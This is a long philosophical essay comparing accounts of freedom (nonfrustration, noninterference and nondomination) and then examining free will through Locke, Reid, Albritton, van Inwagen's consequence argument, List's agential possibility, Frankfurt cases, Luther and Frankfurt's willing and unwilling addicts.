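An invented example shows how far the two measures can diverge. Suppose that a woman faces three doors and will want to go through exactly one of them. The probability that she will want the first is 0.8, and the probabilities for the second and third are 0.1 each. Only the first door is open. Her chance of getting what she wants is:

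(0.8 × 1) + (0.1 × 0) + (0.1 × 0) = 0.8

So she will probably get what she wants, but only one option in three is open. Now suppose that her tastes change, and the probabilities become 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. The calculation becomes:

(0.1 × 1) + (0.8 × 0) + (0.1 × 0) = 0.1

Her chance of getting what she wants has fallen from 0.8 to 0.1, although the locks have not changed and one of the three doors is still open. If she instead trains herself to want only the first door, the open one, her chance rises to 1, but she is then in the position of the contented slave.

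Pettit states the difference between Hobbes and Berlin with a similar formula. For a choice between A and B, he writes P(A) for the probability that the agent chooses A, and P(Int if A) for the probability that someone would interfere if she did. According to Pettit, Hobbes thinks that freedom is more probable the lower this sum is:

P(A) × P(Int if A) + P(B) × P(Int if B)

In the original three-door case, the corresponding sum is (0.8 × 0) + (0.1 × 1) + (0.1 × 1) = 0.2, which is her chance of being frustrated. Berlin leaves out P(A) and P(B) because he requires the probability of interference to be low for each option, however likely she is to choose it.

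The two measures agree when she is equally likely to want each door. Her chance of getting what she wants is then one in three, the same as the share of doors that are open, and the two match for any number of doors. Counting open doors is therefore like estimating how often people would get what they want if we knew nothing about their wants. That may be a reason to count doors when we are designing a building or a law for strangers, even if we ultimately care whether they get what they want.

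### From adaptation to ingratiation

Pettit accepts Berlin's objection to nonfrustration but thinks that Berlin should have gone further. In *The Instability of Freedom as Noninterference*, he argues that similar reasoning also defeats noninterference. The argument from adaptation, using the case of a prisoner, goes roughly like this:

1. Suppose that nonfrustration is enough for freedom.
2. Then a prisoner who wants to live outside is unfree, because his door is locked.
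3. But he could make himself free, without doing anything about the lock, by coming to prefer life inside.
4. That is absurd. People cannot make themselves free just by adapting their preferences to what is closed to them.
5. So nonfrustration is not enough for freedom.

Pettit's argument from ingratiation has the same form. Suppose that a powerful doorkeeper can open or close doors as he pleases:

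1. Suppose that noninterference is enough for freedom.
2. Then someone is unfree if the doorkeeper is disposed to close one of her doors.
3. But she could make herself free, without reducing the doorkeeper's power, by flattering him until he leaves every door open.
4. That is absurd. People cannot make themselves free just by ingratiating themselves with someone who has power over them.
5. So noninterference is not enough for freedom.

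Pettit concludes that freedom requires nondomination, which means that every option is open and nobody has the power to close one. He associates this view with the republican tradition in political thought. His example is Nora in Henrik Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Her husband, Torvald, is fond of her and indulges her, but she depends on his staying fond of her. He has this power over her whether or not he wants it.

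Suppose that a doorkeeper controls the second and third of the three doors, and that nobody can close the first.

| Situation | Chance that she gets what she wants | Doors open | Open doors that nobody can close |
|---|---|---|---|
| She probably wants the first door; the doorkeeper keeps the others shut | 0.8 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| She probably wants the second door; he keeps it and the third shut | 0.1 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
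| She learns to want only the first door; he keeps the others shut | 1 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| She probably wants the first door; she charms him into opening the others | 1 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

An agent who adapts her wants is more likely to satisfy them, but she has no more open doors than before. If she charms the doorkeeper, he opens two doors for her, but they aren't secure, because he could still shut them tomorrow.

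### Whether the parallel holds

The two arguments have the same form, but step 4 is much easier to believe in the first. The door is locked if the contented prisoner changes his mind and tries to leave, whereas the third door opens if the woman who charmed the doorkeeper changes her mind and tries it. She has gained two options. Getting them by flattery may be humiliating, but it does not seem absurd to say that she is freer than she was, just as it would not be absurd to say this of a prisoner who had bribed a guard to leave the gate unlocked.

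Flattery can sometimes make a person free. A slave might charm his master into signing the papers that release him, and republicans would agree that he was then free. They object only to ingratiation that leaves the master's power intact. So we can accept step 4 only if we already think that someone's unused power makes others less free, which is what the argument was meant to establish.

Ian Carter, Matthew Kramer and other critics have tried to explain what is wrong with having a doorkeeper in terms of noninterference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they argue that people who must bow and scrape to get what they want have fewer combinations of actions available. The woman can go through the third door or be rude to the doorkeeper, but she may be unable to do both. They also argue that people subject to someone's arbitrary power are usually more likely to face interference.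 On this view, nondomination is valuable because it tends to keep options open, and Pettit would have given a good argument for certain institutions without discovering another kind of freedom.

Pettit's formulas help show where he and these critics disagree. Suppose the doorkeeper is friendly nine days in ten, when he opens both of his doors, and hostile on the tenth, when he shuts them. The average number of open doors is 1 + 0.9 + 0.9 = 2.8. If flattery makes him friendly on 99 days in 100, the average rises to 2.98. Critics who rely on probability can say the agent has become freer. Pettit requires the probability of interference to be low for each option even if the doorkeeper turns hostile, and flattery doesn't change what he would do then. Like Berlin, Pettit refuses to average over what the agent might want, but he also refuses to average over what the doorkeeper might want.

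It is not clear that Berlin's reason for refusing to measure freedom by what the agent wants also supports Pettit's refusal to count an option as open when it depends on a doorkeeper's goodwill. To find out whether an option is open, we imagine the agent trying each door while the doors stay as they are, and the doorkeeper's mood is part of how they are. Similarly, we do not usually say that a road is closed today because it would be closed if it had snowed. Pettit can reply that the doorkeeper's goodwill, unlike the weather, belongs to another person, and that anyone who depends on it is subject to that person's will. This is a serious objection to having doorkeepers, but it is a separate argument about relations between people and does not follow from the case of the contented slave.

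Republicans also deny that a low probability of interference is enough for freedom. In another example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a kind husband is very unlikely to restrict his wife, but the norms of their society would permit him to. Republicans hold that she is unfree because he could interfere, however unlikely that is. They add that his power affects how other people treat her, for instance when she looks for a job.

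If the mere possibility of interference takes away freedom, nobody is free, since a stranger could stab me in the street this afternoon. Pettit and Quentin Skinner have responded that only the possibility of interference with impunity takes away freedom. But no society punishes every stabbing, and even certain punishment would not prevent all of them. Keith Dowding and Thomas Simpson have raised the related objection that almost any set of people could overpower me if they coordinated, so countless possible gangs seem to dominate everyone. Frank Lovett and Pettit answered in 2018 that a group dominates someone only if its members are aware of one another's intentions and have an obvious strategy for acting together. Simpson replied that plenty of large groups would still meet these conditions.

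Sean Ingham and Lovett proposed another test in 2019. Suppose everyone learned that a particular husband would never interfere with his wife. In a society where people expect husbands to be domineering, this news would change how people act. An employer who had assumed he would make her resign might now offer her a job. In a society where nobody expects husbands to interfere, the news would change nothing. According to Ingham and Lovett, we can ignore the possibility of interference only in the second society, so the wife is dominated in the first but not the second.

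Critics object that this is just a roundabout way of saying that interference is improbable enough to disregard. They also describe a terminally ill wife who, as everyone knows, is too depressed to want to leave the house. Her husband could lock her in whenever he liked. Learning that he never would do so would not change anyone's behaviour, so by this test he does not dominate her. This looks like a version of the contented slave. The husband's power does not count under the test because the wife does not want to do what he could prevent. Lovett and Ingham have replied, and the dispute continues.

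So I think the argument from adaptation succeeds, but the argument from ingratiation shows less than Pettit claims. One can reasonably object to depending on a doorkeeper's mood, and call freedom from such dependence a kind of freedom. But someone can think the contented slave is unfree because his doors are locked without also thinking that an open door with a doorkeeper takes away freedom as a locked door does.

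### How much an obstacle counts

Noninterference also faces a difficulty, because measuring freedom by counting open options can give silly results. In "What's Wrong with Negative Liberty" (1979), Charles Taylor compared Britain with communist Albania, which had banned religion but had very few traffic lights. Only a minority of Londoners worshipped in public, and most of those did so once a week, whereas traffic lights stopped nearly everyone every day. If we just count the acts that each country prevented, Albania might be the freer country. Taylor thought this was plainly wrong because religion matters more to people than driving through a junction without stopping, and an obstacle restricts freedom more seriously when it blocks a more important purpose.

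Taylor's view differs from nonfrustration because it weighs freedoms by the importance of a person's purposes, not by the strength of their desires at the moment. A driver who is late may want nothing more than to get through the lights, and a believer may have no wish to pray until Sunday. But the view still has to specify which purposes count. If they are the purposes people actually have, the contented slave can again become freer by changing them. If they are the purposes people ought to have, or would have if they understood themselves better, the slave remains unfree, but someone has to decide what those purposes are. Taylor accepted that people can be wrong about their own purposes. Berlin worried that rulers who claim to know a person's real purposes will coerce him and say that they are setting him free.

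Defenders of a value-neutral definition reply to Taylor that the amount of freedom people have is separate from its value. On this view, the ban on religion is worse than the traffic lights because it takes away something more valuable, even if it does not take away more freedom. In "Counterfactual Success and Negative Freedom" (2007), Keith Dowding and Martin van Hees explain that a value-neutral definition is meant to avoid Berlin's problem, which returns if preferences enter into the definition of freedom. But they argue that leaving preferences out altogether also has counterintuitive results.

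A value-neutral theorist can also dispute Taylor's count. Traffic lights prevent people from crossing a junction for a minute or so. A ban on religion prevents them from building churches, printing prayer books, teaching their children to pray, gathering on Sundays, and combining any of these with the rest of their lives. If we count combinations of actions, the ban might prevent far more of them than the lights do. This is plausible but difficult to check, because the result depends on how we divide up actions, and there seems to be no obviously correct way to do that. Walking through a door slowly might be a different option from walking through it quickly, and we may be tempted to ignore the difference because nobody cares about it.

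Separating freedom from its value lets us acknowledge that some freedoms are bad. Hiruta reports Berlin's view that a torturer's liberty to inflict pain is a genuine freedom, though a wholly undesirable one. Locke took the opposite view in his political writings, where he denied that a law confines us if it "hedges us in only from bogs and precipices" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). But a fence around a bog still removes the option of walking into it, even if keeping people out is a good reason to build the fence.

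Weighting freedoms by importance may also make the idea of an overall amount of freedom redundant. Ronald Dworkin, and John Rawls in his later work, thought that only particular liberties matter, such as freedom of religion, and that other values determine which ones. If Taylor's weights come from those other values, we could skip the total and ask whether people have the liberties that matter. I suspect people often do this when they call one country freer than another.

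### What each measure is good for

Nonfrustration is useful for predicting whether someone will be frustrated. If Allison is going out on foot, for example, she is unlikely to complain to the neighbour who parked across the garage. Nonfrustration also helps in deciding which obstacle to remove first, because the benefit of removing an obstacle depends on what the person wants. In the original three-door case, unlocking the second door would raise the woman's chance of getting what she wants by only 0.1, but after her tastes change it would raise that chance by 0.8.

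When comparing people's situations, it is usually better to look at which options are open to them than at how satisfied they are, because a difference in satisfaction might come from a difference in what they want. This is especially important when the obstacles may have shaped those wants. If the inmates of one prison complain less than those of another, they may have better conditions or they may have given up. A list of what each prison allows would help us find out which. We don't need to reduce the list to a single number, and we can include Taylor's point by marking which of the closed options matter most.

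Nondomination is the right measure for judging relations of power. Suppose two tenants live in identical flats under identical rules, but one has a lease and the other has a kind landlord who could evict her at will. They have the same options today and may be equally content, but the tenant without a lease has a reason to keep her landlord happy. Whether this makes her less free or only less secure, a lease would solve her problem better than a kinder landlord would.

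## Whether the will itself can be free

Luke's fear of open spaces makes him unable to choose to leave his house, although he could leave if he did choose to. His case suggests that people need some freedom in forming their wills as well as freedom of action. Locke thought it makes no sense to ask whether the will is free, although he later described something that looks very much like a free will.

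### Locke's two reasons for dismissing the question

Locke compares asking whether a man's will is free to asking whether his sleep is swift or his virtue square. On his view, the will is the power to direct one's own thoughts and movements, and freedom is the power to act or not act as one wills. Since only agents have powers, a person can have both a will and freedom, but the will itself cannot have freedom.

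This corrects a way of speaking but doesn't settle whether Luke is free to will. Locke saw this, and thought people were really disputing that question. He asked whether someone can avoid willing one way or the other, and whether she can will whichever of two actions she pleases.

Suppose a man is out walking when someone suggests that he stop, and he must either stop or carry on. Locke thought he would do either only because he willed it, so he cannot avoid willing. Leibniz replied that a thing may fail to happen simply because nobody has decided on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts Leibniz's example of judges in ancient Athens who could not decide a case and adjourned it for a hundred years. The defendant escaped conviction without anyone deciding to acquit him. Locke may still be right about the walker, who has to keep willing his steps, but he seems to be wrong about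 someone in an armchair who puts off deciding whether to get up.

Locke's argument about willing whichever action one pleases is more important. It goes roughly as follows:

1. Someone is free with respect to an action only if whether she does it depends on what she wills.
2. Suppose that willing to walk is itself something Allison can be free with respect to. Then whether she wills to walk must depend on a prior act of will.
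3. If that prior act must also be free, it must depend on a still earlier one, and so on without end.
4. Wherever the series stops, the last act of will is not free.

Locke concluded that asking whether a man is free to will whichever he pleases is asking whether he "can will what he wills", a question he thought needed no answer. Most commentators think he took the answer to be obviously no. Samuel Rickless and Don Garrett think he took it to be obviously yes, because a person plainly can will whatever she actually wills. On their reading, the regress is a problem only for people who think that willing to will is something more than willing.

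On either reading, the regress arises from applying to the will a definition designed for actions. The argument shows that an act of will cannot get its freedom from an earlier act of will, but it leaves open whether one can be free in forming one's will in some other way. It also does not help explain how Luke differs from someone who stays at home because he prefers to.

### The power to suspend a desire

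In the first edition of the *Essay*, Locke held that whatever appears to be the greater good determines a person's will. His friend William Molyneux objected that this makes every sin a mistake of the understanding, and that it seems harsh to damn people for understanding no better than they do. In the second edition (1694), Locke held instead that "uneasiness", meaning pain or unsatisfied desire, determines the will. His example is a drunkard who sees that drink is ruining his health and his estate. Between bouts he resolves to stop, but then he misses his companions and his usual glass, and this uneasiness takes him back to the tavern.

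According to Locke, the most pressing uneasiness usually determines the will, but we can suspend a desire, keeping it from moving us to act while we examine whether satisfying it would really make us happy. He called this power "the source of all liberty". Once we have examined the desire, our judgement determines what we will. Locke did not think this takes away any freedom. If someone opens a prisoner's door on a dark and stormy night, the prisoner is free to leave, even though the weather determines his choice to stay.

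Locke used the idea of suspension to reply to Molyneux. Someone who chooses badly may be doing what he judges best at the time, but he is to blame if he judged hastily when he could have stopped to think. Locke wrote that such a person has "vitiated his own palate" and must answer for the sickness that follows.

But Locke now seemed to say both that people are not free in willing and that they sometimes are. Vere Chappell, in *Locke on the Suspension of Desire* (1998), reads the first edition as denying that any act of willing is free. By the fifth edition, Locke said that a man is at liberty in respect of willing when he chooses some distant good as an end. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Chappell thinks this contradicts what Locke had said about the regress, whereas Rickless and Garrett find no contradiction. They point out that in the fifth edition Locke denied only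 that we can avoid willing when someone proposes an action "as presently to be done". Someone considering whether to take up medicine can put off the decision, even if a man in mid-stride cannot. What Locke said about the regress also creates no conflict if he thought the answer to his own question was obviously yes.

Walsh (2010), in *'Things' for 'Actions'*, argues that the regress led Locke to introduce the suspension of desire. In July 1693 Locke wrote to Molyneux that he had mistakenly put "things" for "actions" in the chapter, and that correcting this had given him a new view of the subject. The first edition had said that whenever a *thing* in our power comes to mind, we must will one way or the other about it. If an act of will counts as such a thing, we must also will about our willing, and the regress begins. Changing the word to "action" prevents this, provided that acts of will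 are not themselves actions. Walsh thinks the correction showed Locke that he had left the mind nothing to do, since it merely *has* its desires and volitions, whereas suspending a desire is something it does. This explanation of a puzzling letter is ingenious, but it depends on denying that acts of will are actions for Locke, and Chappell thinks that they are.

A harder problem is what determines whether someone suspends a desire. According to Walsh's later paper *Locke and the Power to Suspend Desire*, Locke's correspondent Philippus van Limborch thought that nothing prior could determine it, and pressed Locke on the point. Locke's text suggests otherwise, since he writes that the same necessity that makes us pursue happiness also makes us pause and examine our desires. But this leaves unexplained why the drunkard did not pause on his way to the tavern. If his desire for happiness was too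 weak at that moment to make him pause, Molyneux can object that it is harsh to damn him for that as well.

Even so, Locke had identified an ability to suspend desires that most people have and that does not obviously involve a regress. The drunkard could suspend his desire for another drink by walking round the block first, without having to will to will anything.

### Reid's answer to the regress

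The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid thought that freedom of action was not enough for morality. In his *Essays on the Active Powers of Man* (1788), he defined the liberty of a moral agent as "a power over the determinations of his own will". In his view, a man acts freely if he had the power to will or not to will what he did, but not if his willing followed necessarily from his circumstances or from something involuntary in his own mind.

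Reid avoided Locke's regress by holding that the agent causes a free act of will, so no earlier act of will is needed. On his view, when Allison decides to walk the dog, she causes the decision herself, and no event inside her makes it inevitable. Her motives do not cause it either. Reid compared motives to advice, which can influence a person but leaves her free to ignore it. Philosophers now call views like his agent-causal.

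The regress may return in another form. Reid held that every event has a cause, and that an agent causes something by exerting a power. If Allison's exertion of her power is an event, it too needs a cause, and she would have to exert her power in order to exert it. A follower of Reid can answer that her exertion is her causing of the decision, and that a causing needs no cause. This stops the regress, though critics may feel that it does so only by refusing to explain further.

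C. D. Broad raised another difficulty in a 1934 lecture. If Allison herself caused her decision, and no change in her did, it is hard to see why the decision came at three o'clock instead of four, since she existed all afternoon. The dog scratched at the door at three, but on Reid's view this could only have been a reason for her decision, not its cause. Reid's account describes what many people believe about themselves when they deliberate, but it is less successful at explaining how an agent could have the power they believe they have.

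### Albritton and the chained man

Rogers Albritton went further than Reid and doubted whether obstacles can limit the will at all. He did so in "Freedom of Will and Freedom of Action", his 1985 presidential address to the American Philosophical Association's western division, which the website Information Philosopher quotes. Elizabeth Anscombe had written that a man in chains has no freedom of will to walk. Albritton replied that chaining a man up reduces his ability to do what he wills but leaves his will as free as ever.

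This is clearly right about a man who does not know that he is in chains. He can will to get up and then discover that he can't, like Allison at her snowed-in door. It is less clear about a man who knows he is chained, because on Locke's account people can will only what they think is in their power, so he may want very much to walk but can no longer will to. Albritton could answer that having fewer things to will does not make someone's will less free, just as a diner with a short menu does not choose less freely than one with a long menu.

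A phobia is a better test because it acts on the choice itself. Albritton's view could accommodate some phobias by treating the fear as an obstacle to action. If someone resolves to go out but reaches the door and finds that she can't walk any further, then she has willed to go and fear has stopped her, as a locked door might. Other people with phobias might be able to choose to go out but find the prospect so dreadful that they never do. If they ran outside when the house caught fire, that would be evidence that they could choose to. Locke made a similar point when he wrote that no one should say he cannot govern his passions, since what he can do "before a prince or a great man" he can also do alone.

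If we take Luke's case as stated, he cannot choose to go out. Neither description fits him, because he does not will to go out and then fail, and he is not weighing the costs and deciding against it. Albritton's defender would have to say either that there are no such people, which is a bold claim about psychology, or that Luke's will is free even though he cannot will to go out.

Addiction seems to be a more mixed case. Locke's drunkard wills to go to the tavern when he goes, but an hour earlier he willed to stay sober. One could say that his will is entirely free but weak. *Freedom and strength of will* (Hoffman, 1995) discusses Albritton and Descartes, who both held that nothing can constrain the will, and the contrast in the paper's title suggests defending them in this way. This defence resembles Hobbes's claim that a man kept in bed by illness lacks power, not liberty.

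The defence works well for someone who gives in but could have held out with more effort. Many drinkers seem to be like this, at least some of the time, since they will put off a drink for a good enough reason. But if no reason or effort available to the drunkard would have got him to choose otherwise, he lacks the strength to *will* something else. Saying that he was free to will it is like telling the man in bed that he is at liberty to get up. Albritton seems to be right about chains and many ordinary temptations, but his claim holds for the worst phobias and addictions only if "free" implies very little about what someone is able to choose.

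### The consequence argument

Albritton also asked whether people are about as deterministic as alarm clocks, and called this "an awful question". Unlike a phobia, determinism would affect everyone's choices. The best-known argument that it would leave nobody free is the consequence argument, which Peter van Inwagen set out in "The Incompatibility of Free Will and Determinism" (1975) and developed in *An Essay on Free Will* (1983).

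Suppose that determinism is true, and that Allison decides this afternoon to stay in. Let D be the fact that she decides this, P the complete state of the world at some time before there were any people, and L the laws of nature. Let N(x) mean that x is true and that nobody has, or ever had, any choice about it. One version of the argument runs:

1. Necessarily, if P and L are true, then D is true. This follows from determinism.
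2. So, necessarily, if P is true, then if L is true, D is true. This is step 1 rearranged.
3. N(if P, then if L, then D), because nobody has a choice about a necessary truth.
4. N(P), because nobody has a choice about the distant past.
5. So N(if L, then D). This follows from steps 3 and 4 by the rule that if N(x) and N(if x, then y), then N(y).
6. N(L), because nobody has a choice about the laws of nature.
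7. So N(D), by the same rule. Nobody, including Allison, has any choice about her decision.

The argument doesn't assume that the past or the laws of nature force Allison to act against her wishes, so pointing out that she was doing what she wanted doesn't answer it. It also applies to everyone else. If it is sound, determinism would mean that no one has a choice about anything they do.

The rule used in steps 5 and 7 is the least obvious part of the argument, and Thomas McKay and David Johnson found a counterexample to it in 1996. Suppose I could toss a coin but don't. The coin does not land heads, and I have no choice about that, since I can't make it land heads. I also have no choice about its not landing tails. Together with the principle in step 3, van Inwagen's rule implies that I have no choice about both facts together. But I do, because I could toss the coin, and it would then land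 heads or tails. Van Inwagen accepted the counterexample. Defenders of the argument have repaired it by reading N(x) more strictly, to mean that nothing anyone could have done might have made x false. Since tossing the coin might have made it land heads, the example is no longer a counterexample, and the premises about the past and the laws remain about as plausible as they were.

Compatibilists who accept the repaired rule can deny that the past or the laws are fixed in the required sense. *No Easy Compatibilism* says that many philosophers find both responses too hard to accept. David Lewis tried to lessen this difficulty in 1981. He agreed that nobody can break a law of nature, but he thought that Allison could have decided to go out, and that if she had, the laws would have been slightly different. On his view, she is able to do something that would have required a different law, but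 she is not able to cause any law to fail. This view is consistent, and it shows that compatibilists need not credit people with miraculous powers. Whether it is believable that she could have made a decision that would have required different laws is close to what the two sides originally disagreed about.

### Possibility at the level of agency

In *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise* (2011), the philosopher Christian List agrees with incompatibilists that free will requires the possibility of doing otherwise, and he rejects the conditional analysis of that possibility. But he argues against them that what is possible depends on the level at which we describe the world. Determinism implies that only one future is *physically* possible, yet more than one course of action may still be possible *for the agent*.

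List's argument relies on psychology describing people much more coarsely than physics does. He calls the coarse description an agential state, which includes the agent's psychology and her visible surroundings. The physical state fixes the agential state, but many different arrangements of particles can realise the same agential state, such as Allison deliberating about a walk.

A toy version of his model needs only two possible histories and two moments. At 2:59, the world is in micro-state m1 or m2. Under the laws, m1 always leads to m3 and m2 always leads to m4.

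| | Micro-state at 2:59 | Micro-state at 3:00 | Agential state at 2:59 | Agential state at 3:00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **History A** | m1 | m3 | Deliberating | Decides to walk |
| **History B** | m2 | m4 | Deliberating | Decides to stay |

List defines determinism as the condition that if two possible histories are the same up to some time, they stay the same forever. The micro-level meets this condition, since histories A and B already differ at 2:59. At the agential level, the histories are the same at 2:59, when Allison is deliberating in both, but differ at 3:00. So the agential level is indeterministic, even though it depends entirely on a deterministic micro-level.

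He then defines something as possible at a time if it happens in at least one possible history that matches the actual one up to that time. Suppose the actual history is A. At the micro-level, no other history matches A up to 2:59, so it is not possible for Allison to decide to stay. At the agential level, both histories match, so it is possible for her to decide either to walk or to stay. According to List, this is what we ordinarily mean when we say that she could have done otherwise.

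The model still limits what an agent can do. If snow blocks the door, that is part of the agential state, and no history with that state continues with Allison out in the street. The model also handles Luke's case correctly, which the conditional analysis failed to do. If no history that shares his psychological state includes his choosing to go out, he cannot choose it.

An obvious objection is that Allison seems to have a second possibility only because we don't know her micro-state. She is in either m1 or m2, and if she is in m1, she is going to walk. We say she might stay only because "deliberating" doesn't specify her micro-state, just as a forecaster says it might rain because he has too few measurements.

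List's answer starts from what he calls the naturalistic ontological attitude, the view that our best scientific theories should guide us about what exists and what is possible. Our best theories of human behaviour treat people as choosing between options. Options do not appear in fundamental physics, but neither do beliefs or intentions, and few people conclude that those are products of our ignorance. His definition also does not depend on what anyone knows, since two possible histories would still contain the state of deliberating and continue differently if somebody had measured every particle in Allison's brain. He allows that science could prove him wrong, because there would be no branches at the agential level if psychologists found that people's psychological states and surroundings always fix what they choose.

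This seems to answer the charge of ignorance adequately, but an opponent can restate the objection without mentioning knowledge. Allison had no choice about whether she was in m1 or m2, and that state determined what she would do. List can reply that this mixes two levels, since "having a choice" belongs to psychology and m1 belongs to physics. But both levels describe the same woman at the same time, and she is in m1 even if psychology has no term for that state.

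Several critics have tried to make this connection precise. Gebharter (2019), in *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon*, builds a probabilistic model from assumptions he thinks List must accept, and in this model physical determinism rules out doing otherwise at the agential level. *Compatibilist Libertarianism* uses an example called the atomic slit case to argue that physical details can bear on what is possible for an agent. These objections suggest that List has not met the incompatibilists' demand that Allison's decision be open given everything about the world at 2:59. His account may still describe well what she assumes when she deliberates, since she has to decide without consulting her micro-state.

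### The standby intervener

In "Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility" (1969), Frankfurt argued against the principle that people are morally responsible for an action only if they were able to do something else instead. If he is right, Allison's responsibility does not depend on her being able to do otherwise, and the consequence argument matters much less.

In Frankfurt's example, a man called Black wants another man, Jones, to perform a certain action. Black would rather not reveal his plan, so he waits until Jones is about to make up his mind. If it becomes clear that Jones is going to decide on something else, Black will make him decide on and do what Black wants, perhaps through a device in Jones's brain. But Jones decides for his own reasons to do exactly what Black wanted, and Black never intervenes. Jones could not have done otherwise, but he seems just as responsible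 as he would have been without Black there.

The case resembles Locke's locked room, with Black in place of the lock. But the man in the locked room could have decided to leave, and we might blame him for not deciding to keep his appointment. Black would prevent Jones from either deciding or acting otherwise. So the example is meant to remove freedom of choice, in the sense of alternatives for the will, while leaving Jones responsible.

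Robert Kane and David Widerker replied with a dilemma about how Black knows what Jones will decide. Suppose Jones always blushes beforehand if he is going to decide as Black wishes.

- If the blush, or whatever causes it, guarantees the decision, then something before the decision determined it. An incompatibilist will not agree that Jones is responsible, and Frankfurt cannot assume that he is without begging the question.
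- If the blush does not guarantee the decision, Jones can still decide otherwise after blushing. He then has an alternative, and the example does not show that responsibility is possible without one.

Black could wait to see what Jones actually decides, but by then it is too late to prevent the decision.

John Martin Fischer has defended Frankfurt against the first half of the dilemma. He accepts that we should not assume Jones is responsible if determinism is true, but argues that the example still shows that Black's presence makes no difference. If Jones is not responsible, the reason must be how his decision came about, and not merely that he had no alternative. This is a good reply, but it establishes less than Frankfurt claimed. An incompatibilist can agree that Black is irrelevant and say that the earlier cause of Jones's decision excuses him.

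Other philosophers have looked for cases that avoid the dilemma. In one by Derk Pereboom, a man called Joe is tempted to claim a tax deduction that he knows is illegal. Given his psychology, he could decide against it only if he first paid more attention to the moral reasons, though paying attention would not guarantee that he did. A neuroscientist has implanted a device that will make him decide to cheat if he ever becomes that attentive. He never does, and he decides to cheat without the device being triggered. Nothing determined his decision, yet he could not have decided otherwise.

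Widerker answers that Joe had an alternative that matters, since he could have thought harder about whether cheating was wrong. This is somewhat persuasive, because we would blame Joe partly for not thinking, as Locke blamed people for choosing in haste. But thinking harder would not have kept Joe honest, since it would have triggered the device. It is odd to blame him for cheating only because he could have done something else that would also have led him to cheat.

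List's distinction between levels suggests a different response. He notes that we can separate an agent's own state from that of his surroundings. Black's plans belong to Jones's surroundings, so we can say that Jones's own psychology left both decisions open and only his situation ruled one out. This response is less natural once Black has put a device in Jones's brain, because it is then harder to separate Jones from his surroundings.

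### Luther's "I can do no other"

Frankfurt's examples require devices, but the famous case of Martin Luther does not. In 1521, the authorities demanded that he either reaffirm or renounce his criticism of the Catholic Church. He reaffirmed it, and supposedly said, "Here I stand; I can do no other." He seems to have been taking full responsibility for his action, not excusing it, while saying that he had no alternative.

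In *Elbow Room* (1984), Daniel Dennett took Martin Luther at his word that he could not recant. As List (2025) explains Dennett's reading in *Can AI systems have free will?*, Luther's conscience made recanting impossible, but we still regard his stand as free because he was its author. On this view, free will does not require alternatives.

List thinks that Luther was able to recant, but only by abandoning his values, which he was not prepared to do. People often say "I can't" in this sense. Someone who says she can't come to dinner because it is her daughter's birthday does not mean that she is incapable of coming.

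This reading has to explain why Luther's stand was more than a matter of chance, since his choice might look arbitrary if his whole history up to that moment allowed him to go either way. Rabinowicz and List (2014), in *Two intuitions about free will*, answer that a free action needs the agent's endorsement as well as an alternative. They conclude that both requirements can hold together, but that free will cannot generally require the possibility of doing otherwise *with endorsement*. Luther could have recanted, but not while endorsing his recantation. On their view, the endorsement must also cause the action without making it necessary. In a later paper, also titled *Two intuitions about free will*, Rabinowicz (2024) still thinks this proposal was on the right track but wants to revise its formal model.

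List's reading is probably better for the historical Luther. His questioners presumably thought he could recant, or there would have been little point in demanding it. But we can imagine a Luther whose convictions were so strong that no argument, bribe or threat could have moved him. List would have to say that this man did not act freely, while Dennett could say that he did. It would be strange to admire him less for being incorruptible. Locke would have agreed with Dennett, since he thought that God cannot choose what is not good and is no less free for it.

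Kane's compromise is that an action can be free even if the agent's character settled it, provided that the agent helped form that character through earlier undetermined choices. The incorruptible Luther may then have been free when he took his stand, because he could once have become a different sort of man. Alternatives still matter on this view, but we would need to know about Luther's youth to say whether he acted freely in 1521.

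If Luther was free despite being unable to choose otherwise, that inability alone cannot make Luke unfree. Something in each man's own mind rules out one of his options. But Luke would presumably be glad to lose his fear, whereas Luther would not have wanted to lose his convictions.

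## What makes an action the agent's own

An addict may resent his craving as Luke resents his fear. With the drug on the table and nobody in his way, he can do what he most strongly desires, but he may still say the desire is not his.

When a man says that a craving is not his own, his claim is literally false, because he is the one who has the craving. But he seems to mean something true by it, and the main accounts of ownership are attempts to explain what that is.

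### Frankfurt's three addicts

Frankfurt's 1971 essay explains the addict's remark by distinguishing desires to do things from desires about one's own desires. It adds three terms to that of the will, the desire that moves an agent to act:

- A first-order desire is a desire to do something or not to do it, such as the desire to take a drug.
- A second-order desire is a desire to have a certain first-order desire.
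- A second-order volition is a desire that a certain first-order desire be one's will.

Frankfurt illustrates second-order desires with a doctor who treats addicts and thinks he would help them better if he knew how the craving feels. The doctor wants to want the drug, but he does not want to take it, and he may even arrange things so that he can't. He has a second-order desire without a second-order volition. A man has a second-order volition if he wants his desire to concentrate on his work to be the one that moves him to act. He must already have some desire to concentrate, but he may not act on it.

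Frankfurt calls an agent without second-order volitions a wanton. Animals and small children are wantons, and perhaps some adults are too. A wanton can be intelligent and plan carefully how to get what he wants, but he does not care which of his desires moves him to act. Frankfurt thinks that caring about this is essential to being a person.

He then describes three addicts whose cravings have the same physiological cause and are equally irresistible. The unwilling addict hates his addiction and always struggles against it in vain. He wants both to take the drug and to refrain, but he wants the desire to refrain to be his will. By taking sides, he makes that desire more truly his own and withdraws from the other, so he can describe the craving as "a force other than his own". The wanton addict may also have both desires, but he has no preference about which one he acts on. The willing addict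 is delighted with his condition and would try to renew the craving if it began to fade.

For Frankfurt, freedom of the will is the freedom to have the will one wants. In *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*, Sider states this as a condition parallel to the conditional test for freedom of action. An agent whose will is W has freedom of the will if she wanted W to be her will and would have had a different will if she had wanted a different one.

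| | Freedom of action | Freedom of the will | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unwilling addict** | Yes. He does what he wills, and he would refrain if the desire to refrain were his will. | No. He wants a different will and cannot have it. | Apparently not, because he takes the drug against his will. |
| **Willing addict** | Yes, for the same reason. | No. The craving would move him even if he wanted it not to. | He may be responsible, because he has the will he wants. |
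| **Wanton addict** | Yes, for the same reason. | No. He has no view about what his will should be. | Frankfurt does not say, but he lacks what makes the willing addict responsible. |

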